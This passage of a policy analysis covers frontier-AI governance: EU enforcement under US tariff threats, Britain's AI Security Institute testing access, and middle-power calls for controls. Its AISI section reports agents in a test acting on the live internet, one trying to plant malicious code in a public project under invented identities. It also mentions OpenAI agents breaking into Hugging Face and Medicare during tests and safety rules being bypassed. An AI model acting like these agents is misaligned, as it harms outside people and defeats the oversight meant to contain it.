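| Maximum AI Act fine on Alphabet, Google's parent, on Christoph's estimate | More than €9 billion |
| Extra duty if the tariff on EU goods rises from 15% to 20% | Up to €26.5 billion a year |

The largest possible fine on the hypothetical developer is about the same as the fine that provoked Trump's threat in July. The Act calculates fines from the previous year's turnover, so for a company that doubles its sales every year, a 3% fine is 1.5% of its current sales. One company would pay the fine once, while the duty would apply every year and hurt exporters and American customers.

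On these figures, the revenue from a fine would not justify a tariff war. But the purpose of a fine is to make a company obey the rules, so its value depends on the harm this prevents. A single serious cyberattack could cost more than €26.5 billion. The Commission has difficulty making this case because exporters can calculate their tariff losses in advance, while nobody can identify the attacks that testing a model prevented.

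The tariff threat also has to be believable. Carrying it out would raise prices for American consumers and break the Turnberry deal, which gave American industrial goods duty-free access to the EU. Washington has so far imposed no tariff on the EU that it has officially linked to the Google fine.

The threats' effect on decisions the Commission has not yet taken is harder to judge. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, summarising the Financial Times, says the threats have influenced the Commission's handling of cases against American companies over the past 18 months. One European official told the newspaper that Brussels avoids needless provocation on technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure stops it from opening cases. Both accounts may be accurate, since the Commission could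 open a case and then announce its decision at a less sensitive time. In September 2025 it reportedly held back the Google fine for several days because of trade concerns, then imposed it.

The Commission can ask questions and demand test results at little risk, because these steps cost a company far less than a fine and give Trump no large penalty to object to. An order to withdraw a leading model would be the hardest case, because the US government would see it as an attack on a major American company, and European businesses that use the model would also object.

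### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a law for this kind of dispute, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It defines economic coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. Trump's post of July 2026, which threatened the EU because of a particular fine, fits this definition well. The tariffs over industrial capacity would be harder to challenge because their stated purpose is unrelated to EU regulation.

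The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. Member states then decide whether coercion has taken place. This requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. If talks with the other country fail, the Commission can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts or weaker protection for intellectual property. The whole process could take about a year.

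Services are the most relevant part for AI, because the United States sells far more digital services to Europe than it buys. But restricting American cloud computing or AI models would hurt the European companies that depend on them, and Washington could respond by limiting access to chips or models. Exporters would also lose money during the procedure.

The EU did not use the instrument in 2025, when Trump threatened tariffs of up to 50%, and it responded with restraint to his threats in July 2026. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, told Politico that the Commission was avoiding anything legally binding and concentrating on dialogue, according to Lrytas' *„Politico“: Europa mokosi iš savo klaidų* (2026). This restraint has worked tolerably well, since courts have removed some of the tariffs and Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, but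 it does little to convince Washington that the EU would ever retaliate.

### Did American pressure cause the delays?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed a large part of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys will apply from 2 August 2028.

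There is some evidence that the delay was a concession to Washington. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, three months after promising to address digital trade barriers. That month the Financial Times quoted an EU official saying Brussels had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration. American companies also benefit from the delay, because many of them sell high-risk systems in Europe.

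The evidence for pressure from European industry is stronger. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recitals also cite practical reasons: the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Companies would have had to meet the requirements before the standards for meeting them were finished.

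The contents of the package also fit this second explanation better, because a Commission trying to satisfy Trump would have first delayed the rules for general-purpose models, which mainly affect a few American developers. Those rules kept their original date, while the delayed ones burden thousands of European banks, manufacturers and public bodies. The Omnibus even gave the AI Office authority over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT.

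The package also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had opened a case in January 2026 over such images made with Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, a week after the new American tariff proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps that day. American pressure may have made Brussels more willing to accept the delays, but it does not seem to have been their main cause.

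### Enforce the law or negotiate a treaty?

European governments are also seeking a global agreement. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz were among the leaders behind September's appeal to UN members. On 1 December several EU ministers called for a global safety pact, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a treaty is the wrong priority. He told a news agency, in a report carried by the Swiss site cash.ch, that it would take years while the companies carried on as before. He thinks politicians are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, and believes prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the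 companies' irresponsible behaviour.

Spielkamp is right about the timing, because the Commission can demand documents from OpenAI today, while a treaty would need the consent of an American government that rejects the idea. But he is too confident about the penalties. The AI Act contains no prison sentences, prosecutors in hacking cases usually have to prove intent, and a 3% fine reaches a billion euros only if a company's turnover exceeds about €33 billion.

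A government can enforce existing rules while pursuing a treaty. The open letter to EU leaders calls for the full range of enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market, and for an international body that Canada has proposed. The Commission's information requests could also help treaty negotiators learn how often agents escape and which safeguards failed. The companies now hold most of that evidence, and the Commission is one of the few authorities outside the United States that can legally demand it.

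## Can Britain and the other testing institutes check American models?

The European Commission has a legal right to evaluate American AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such right, but developers have let it test many of the leading models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of the tests of a new model, and British ministers spent weeks negotiating with Washington to keep Britain's access.

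### What an institute needs

A testing institute needs access to a model before it goes on sale. Otherwise, criminals can use the model while the tests are still running. Testers also need a version without safety filters, because someone who gets round the filters could use all of the model's capabilities.

AISI is unusually well funded and well staffed. The British government has backed it with £360 million, while its American counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI has hired people from OpenAI and Google, which CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* credits with helping to build trust with the companies. However, former employees may also be reluctant to embarrass old colleagues.

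Computing power affects test results. In its hardest hacking tests, AISI lets a model process up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Performance was still improving at that limit. In other tests it allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time, and it warns that this limit understates what they can do. An institute with only enough computing power for the smaller limit might therefore miss a dangerous ability.

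Finally, someone has to act on the results, and in Britain nobody is obliged to.

### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI published its findings on the model six days later. Its main test was a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

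According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its May report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, says this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would lead the earlier one by at least this much nearly one time in five by chance, even if the two were equally capable. A separate simulation provides better evidence of progress, because the April version could not complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

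The May results also show why models need to be tested more than once. Anthropic had improved Mythos Preview without announcing a new model, so testers who saw only the first version would have underestimated the model.

Neither set of results shows that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the simulated systems, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

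### The July incident

In late July, agents in one of AISI's own tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. The institute ran seven models on two simulated networks 122 times, and this happened in 10 of those runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester.

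AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

Mythos 5 went outside the limits of the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the two models, because one agent's sustained effort accounted for most of these violations, and later agents found and reused material it had left online.

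AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the runs live. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of a general security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI now plans tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and an outside review by METR.

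The incident is a good argument for testing models with their safeguards off, since AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. It is also a warning that a careless institute can harm people in other countries when it tests such models. A developer or the White House could cite that risk as a reason to refuse other institutes access.

### Nobody has to act on the results

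AISI neither approves nor bans models. It passes its findings to the developer, who decides what to fix, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains.

This testing seems to help. AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, according to a government press release, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The developers deserve much of the credit, though AISI's testing probably contributed. But every system AISI had tested by December 2025 was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and no official could have delayed a release for that reason.

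The governing Labour Party promised in its manifesto binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would look at compulsory testing if it seemed useful. By September the government had not introduced a bill. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he said the government would consider a law requiring companies to report serious incidents.

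### Access by invitation

AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Sandle of Reuters reported in August 2026. The companies benefit because AISI finds flaws they can fix before release. But the companies can withhold a model, and AISI's access changed several times in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Did AISI have access before release? |
|---|---|---|
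| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes, according to a British minister |
| Late August | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | No |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not, at the White House's request |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon and others | Yes, after talks with Washington |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no explanation. There is no evidence that it was punishing AISI for the findings about Mythos 5 that AISI had published only weeks earlier, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the new model.

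Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this account to unnamed sources who spoke to Politico, and neither company had confirmed it when ITPro published the article. A senior American official defended the request as "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release a few weeks earlier, so the policy may be to let American officials test models first rather than to prevent Britain from testing them.

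On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal by Washington and a win for Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Narayan did not list all the models AISI was testing. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

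If AISI loses early access to a public model like Opus 5.5, it can still test the model after launch, but any warning would come late and the safeguards may be on. It did not have that option with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to approved partners.

A British law could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain, but it would not bind the US government. If the US government told a company to keep a model from foreign testers, the company could obey both governments only by not selling the model in Britain. The British market is probably too small to make an American developer fight its own government for permission to submit the model.

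### Allies with less access

Britain has still had far better access than other allies. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos Preview, and that the EU's AI Office and the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea did not get it. Anthropic offered the model to partner countries only shortly before the June shutdown. In August Narayan still said that only Britain and the United States could test frontier models before release. Britain lost that advantage with Mythos 5.1.

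Other governments therefore depend partly on what AISI publishes. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). If AISI reports that a model can take over a weakly defended network, Japanese officials can warn Japanese companies. But without access to the model, they can't repeat the test or try the model on the software that Japanese hospitals use.

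### The network of institutes

The institutes also work together. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. That November, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) committed members to advancing AI safety and reducing harm from advanced systems. China and India have similar institutes but are not members.

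The British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how closely results from testers in different countries matched. Anyone can download that model, so they didn't need a developer's permission. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. This work makes the institutes' methods more consistent.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership stayed the same, but the purpose narrowed from reducing harm to improving how governments measure what models can do. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. It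 also described the work more accurately, since the network never had the power to reduce harm directly.

The members completed their first guide to good practice in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. It advises outside testers on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities, making results comparable and keeping records, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to cover AI agents next, and AISI's trouble later that month suggests that such guidance is needed.

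CAISI remains part of the network and was still convening it three months after Britain became coordinator. The guide builds on a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that houses CAISI. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If it left, the other nine members could keep the guide and continue comparing methods, but they would lose a partner inside the government that can decide which American models foreigners may access.

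### The International AI Safety Report

Britain also supports Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, AISI brought together the people who wrote it, and more than thirty governments nominated members of an advisory panel.

The second edition came out in February 2026. The United States had backed the first edition but, from what Bengio said at the time, appears not to have backed this one. This probably did little damage to the contents, because the report mostly reviews published research and makes no policy recommendations. It may matter more for how people use the report. A government that has endorsed a summary of the evidence finds it harder to dismiss that evidence in negotiations, and the United States can now say that it never endorsed the second edition.

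### Can Britain lead?

Burnham, who took office in July 2026, presents Britain as an honest broker between the countries trying to control AI. Britain has a good claim to the role because, through AISI, it has tested more frontier models than any other government outside the United States. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has also said Britain is well placed to lead work on safety guidelines, although an American company has an obvious reason to prefer British leadership to the EU's, since testing in Britain is voluntary.

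Britain's expertise, however, depends on American permission. In July Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could lose access to AI "at the whim" of its partners. Cavanaugh and Singer suggest that Britain support specialised companies, such as makers of AI chips and scientific models, so that it has something to offer the United States and China in return for their technology. That is sensible, but such companies will take years to give Britain much bargaining power.

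For now, the government is careful in public. When an opposition leader asked Burnham in the Commons about the withheld Anthropic model, he said that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out that Britain was also not among the first signatories when more than 20 leaders called for controls on frontier models in September. At around the same time, British ministers were asking Washington for continued access to new models. The two may be unconnected, but a government seeking that access has good reason to avoid publicly demanding compulsory testing. In his speech to the UN General Assembly that month, however, Burnham promised that Britain would lead efforts towards a global agreement on AI.

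Since then, Britain has moved closer to the countries behind the call. On 12 November it signed a statement with Norway, which had led the group jointly with Finland. The two governments will explore how AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, can share testing methods and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no legal obligations and does not mention giving Norway access to American models. The agreement, like a similar one AISI made with Australia's institute in May, spreads British expertise at little political risk.

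Burnham has more ambitious plans for 2027, when Britain will lead the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit that November, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He announced this to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, citing a letter from AISI. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

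Burnham's principles for the compact include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the summit before acting.

The G20 is a useful place to try because the United States and China are both members, along with the EU, Japan, South Korea and India. But it works by consensus, and Washington has signed voluntary texts on AI while rejecting outside checks on its companies. Burnham could probably get Trump's signature by dropping independent verification, the measure that would do the most for frontier safety. He could instead keep it and invite only willing countries to sign, but AISI would then depend for access to models on a government that Britain had openly defied.

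## What have middle powers organised, and what can they carry?

On 20 January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old American-led order had ruptured and was not coming back. He argued that countries like his negotiate from weakness when each deals with a great power alone, so they should work together in different groups for different problems. In his one sentence on AI, he said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run enormous data centres.

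Carney was speaking for middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot dictate terms to others. In AI, the label fits almost every sizeable country except the United States and China, and the countries it covers have little else in common. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make things that frontier developers need. Canada has strong researchers and its own developer, Cohere. Norway has plentiful electricity and the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. India has the population of a great power, but counts as a middle power in AI because no Indian company trains frontier models.

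Carney's sentence was about dependence on foreign technology and did not mention the dangers of frontier models. The text he signed eight months later was mostly about those dangers.

### Who signed the Norway–Finland call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The version on the Finnish president's website (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories that day. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

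Eight of the countries were EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other twelve were Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Türkiye, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the total at 21, perhaps counting Finland twice. She listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, but later lists include France.

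South Korea and Taiwan were also missing from the first list. Of the four places that supply most of the critical chips and chip-making machines, only the Netherlands had signed, so the group could not have threatened a chip embargo.

The group is also broader than the like-minded democracies of Carney's speech. This helps with general warnings, because an AI agent can break into a government website in Kazakhstan as easily as in Canada. But it makes sensitive information harder to share, because few governments would send a working attack method to twenty others, some of which spy on their own critics.

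The leaders made one demand each of companies, governments and UN members. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that they did not ask for a slowdown in AI development.

### Mandatory testing before release

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". This is an odd request to make of companies, because only governments can make testing mandatory. The EU already has such a law and Australia plans one, but the call does not commit the other governments to follow.

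The leaders also don't say which models need testing, which dangers the tests should cover or what result should stop a release. They want "qualified evaluators" with "sufficient access", but don't say who decides whether an evaluator is qualified. Three days before the call, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times. Such a firm may do good work, but a developer that picks its own evaluator has some influence over how thorough the evaluation is. "Sufficient access" could mean a version of the model without safety filters, which Britain's AISI uses, or just an early copy of the public product.

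The most serious gap in the leaders' appeal is that a duty to test AI systems before "deployment" would not make the tests themselves any safer. The leaders justify their appeal by citing AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computers, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare during the company's own tests. A useful rule would have to apply from the first time a company runs a capable agent internally and specify how to isolate the test from other people's systems.

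### Common standards and shared incident reports

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They don't define a serious incident. A definition limited to proven harm might exclude the Medicare intrusion, in which OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. A definition that covered every attempt to leave a test environment would include it, but might also produce more minor reports than officials could handle.

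The call sets no deadline and names no office to receive the reports. It also doesn't specify whether companies must report to governments, which can share only the reports they receive. The Commission is the signatory best placed to share reports, since the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to tell it about serious incidents. But the Act allows it to pass confidential information to foreign regulators only under an agreement that protects the information. Canada, Australia or Singapore would need such an agreement to see what OpenAI reports to the Commission, and the agreement would not require US consent.

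### An institution that acts at capability thresholds

The leaders say UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

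The IAEA can work with thresholds because its inspectors can weigh nuclear material, whereas AI capability is harder to measure. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb.

Suppose states agreed to meet whenever a model could complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in some attempts but not others, so the states would have to decide whether one success was enough or whether the model had to succeed most of the time. They would also have to set the amount of computing power for the test, because the same model might stay below the threshold with less.

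Someone would also need access to the model to check whether it had crossed the line. Most states had no early access to Mythos Preview, so they would have relied on Britain, the United States or Anthropic to tell them.

The leaders also do not say what the states would do once they met. They might exchange information, ask the developer to wait, or take no action. Even a meeting without powers could help by giving governments early notice and forcing them to say publicly what they intended to do. But it would offer much less than the IAEA, whose inspectors have a legal right to visit states that accept its safeguards.

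### From September to December

On 28 October Norway and Finland held a follow-up meeting online. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries took part. Some of these countries may not have signed. Romania, for example, was not on the September list, but its foreign minister attended and offered to share expertise in thematic groups. According to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, experts from interested countries will study ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. The article gives no deadline for their work.

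President Emmanuel Macron of France then brought together a smaller group of states, along with companies. On 9 November about 50 people, mostly on video, discussed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, but Google and Meta did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan as a supporter, which other reports do not.

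The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of threats and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News reports that the signatories will also work towards a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare different companies' models. This would improve on the present system, in which each developer describes its risks in its own way.

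The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Norway–Finland call as part of its groundwork, but only five of the 20 countries that signed the Norway–Finland call in September joined the Paris Call at its launch. Germany, Australia and Singapore were among those that did not. The French presidency's announcement contains no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

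Norway has planned further ahead than most of the signatories. On 6 November its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that frontier model safety would be the country's main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. He said Norway would also use the position to follow up the September call. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the region's ministers adopted a statement on digital sovereignty the same day. The ministers said their countries relied too heavily on a few providers, and pointed to joint work on cloud services and the security of undersea cables.

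Norway will have to change the region's focus. A Nordic-Baltic forum presented 17 recommendations on AI to the same ministers. New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026) highlights five of them, which concern resilience, health care, energy planning, a common AI market and education but do not mention frontier testing.

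A week later, Norway appointed a fast-working expert group to assess what AI means for its basic security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). In their statement of 12 November, published by the Cabinet Office, Norway and Britain also agreed to look for ways their separate AI governance initiatives could support each other. That could connect the September call to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's planned G20 compact, although the statement mentions neither.

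By early December, the call had produced one follow-up meeting, plans for expert talks and a priority for 2027, but no draft treaty, reporting form or list of thresholds. This is a normal pace for diplomacy, but AI models change faster. AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview within about a month.

### What other middle powers have produced

Several other middle powers have organised meetings or projects on AI, most of them before the September call.

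| Country | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Conference of researchers, April 2025 | The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for research on AI safety |
| Canada | G7 summit, June 2025 | A leaders' statement, mainly about adopting AI |
| South Korea | APEC summit, autumn 2025 | A voluntary AI initiative on innovation, skills and infrastructure, accepted by the United States and China |
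| India | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | A non-binding declaration and the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Canada | Agreement with Germany, February 2026 | A Sovereign Technology Alliance to build up AI capacity and reduce dependence |
| Switzerland | Geneva summit, planned for 2027 | No text yet |

Singapore produced the most useful result for frontier safety. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions agreed on what to study in assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling deployed systems. Their agreement is unfunded and non-binding, but it shows that a small country can bring together experts whose governments distrust each other. Switzerland may be able to do the same in Geneva in 2027, since it is aligned with neither superpower.

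South Korea has done more through its own law than through the summits it has hosted. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, ten times the EU's. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. South Korea and the EU, two of the first jurisdictions to regulate frontier models, therefore define them differently, and only the EU's penalties are large enough to matter to frontier developers.

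India sees the subject differently. IANS's *India–Nordic Summit 2026 to help rewrite global tech governance rules* (2026) relays a report that contrasts the New Delhi declaration's focus on development with "security-heavy debates" in Washington and Brussels. The report is promotional, but India's choices are consistent with that contrast. In May it met the Nordic leaders in Oslo to discuss, among other things, cooperation on human-centric AI. It was not among the first signatories of the call that two of those countries launched four months later.

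### Safety rules, access and home-grown models

Middle-power cooperation on AI covers safety rules for other people's models, guaranteed access to those models, and building models of one's own. Politicians often talk about these as a single project. Norway is pursuing all three. It launched the September call to get safety rules. It has also decided to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, and its trade and industry minister hopes this will give Norwegian companies better access to advanced technology, iPress reports.

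Some Norwegians also want the Nordic countries to build language models together. Writing for the Language Council of Norway, Teigland (2026) argues in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* that the region should develop its own models because it is a small market for the technology giants, whose interests don't always match those of the Nordic countries.

These aims can conflict. A government that wants early access to American models has reason to avoid antagonising Washington over rules, as Britain's caution in September suggests. A government with a national developer to protect may also prefer weaker rules. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of the underlying models should regulate themselves. France had a promising new developer, Mistral. Canada could face the same temptation, because Carney's government has announced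 a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere.

Building their own models does little to give middle powers access to frontier capabilities either. A good Norwegian language model can help a school or a public office, but it is unlikely to find the security flaws that an agent like Mythos 5 can. Norway's power grid operators would therefore still need the American model or one nearly as capable. A Nordic model also would not show whether an American one is dangerous.

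The aims of sovereignty and safety can also support each other. Switzerland's public universities released an open language model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. People who have trained a model know where to look for faults in someone else's, and a government can use the same computers to train and test models. Canada or the Nordic countries could therefore get some safety work out of the money they already spend on sovereignty if they reserved part of the computing power for evaluation.

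### Can they act together?

Sceptics doubt that middle powers have enough in common to cooperate on AI. India wants affordable AI for development. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in Macron's meeting and supported more cooperation on assessing risks. But Libnanews reports that she stressed countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The United Arab Emirates wants to host American data centres. None of them is hostile to safety, but they would not all accept the same law or make the same sacrifices for safety.

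Dependence on the United States makes this harder. Norway is joining an American-led alliance meant to secure AI supply chains while asking for an institution that could hold American developers to account. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which also signed the September call, already belong to the alliance. If the United States offered one signatory better terms for leaving the group, the others could do little about it.

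The third objection is about enforcement. The French AI safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. He pointed to the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. The case supports his argument on one point, that a company free to decide whether to report something may decide wrongly.

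Supporters reply that middle powers can gain from cooperation without matching the United States. When the Nordic prime ministers met Carney in Oslo in March, they noted that others were increasingly using technology and trade as "a coercive tool", and promised to work together on economic security, according to Wawa-news' *Joint statement by the Prime Ministers of the Nordic countries and Canada* (2026). Supporters argue that by pooling their markets, research and testing, middle powers can keep some choices that each would lose alone. A country with its own evaluators can at least tell whether an American model is safe enough to run in its hospitals, and whether a cheaper open model would do.

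This reply is convincing for research and evaluation, where nobody has to confront the United States and little is lost if one country drops out. It is weaker for using market access as leverage. The September signatories alone have too few customers to change a large developer's plans. Adding the EU gives them a substantial market, but most of the leverage then comes from a law that the EU would enforce anyway. The other countries can add to that leverage by accepting the EU's tests instead of inventing their own. Norway and Iceland are well placed to do so because they belong to the EU's single market and normally adopt its product rules.

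The sceptics are right about enforcement, except in the case of the European Commission. Its president signed the September call, and it can already fine a developer that hides an incident. No other signatory has comparable power over frontier developers.

### Which tasks they can take on now

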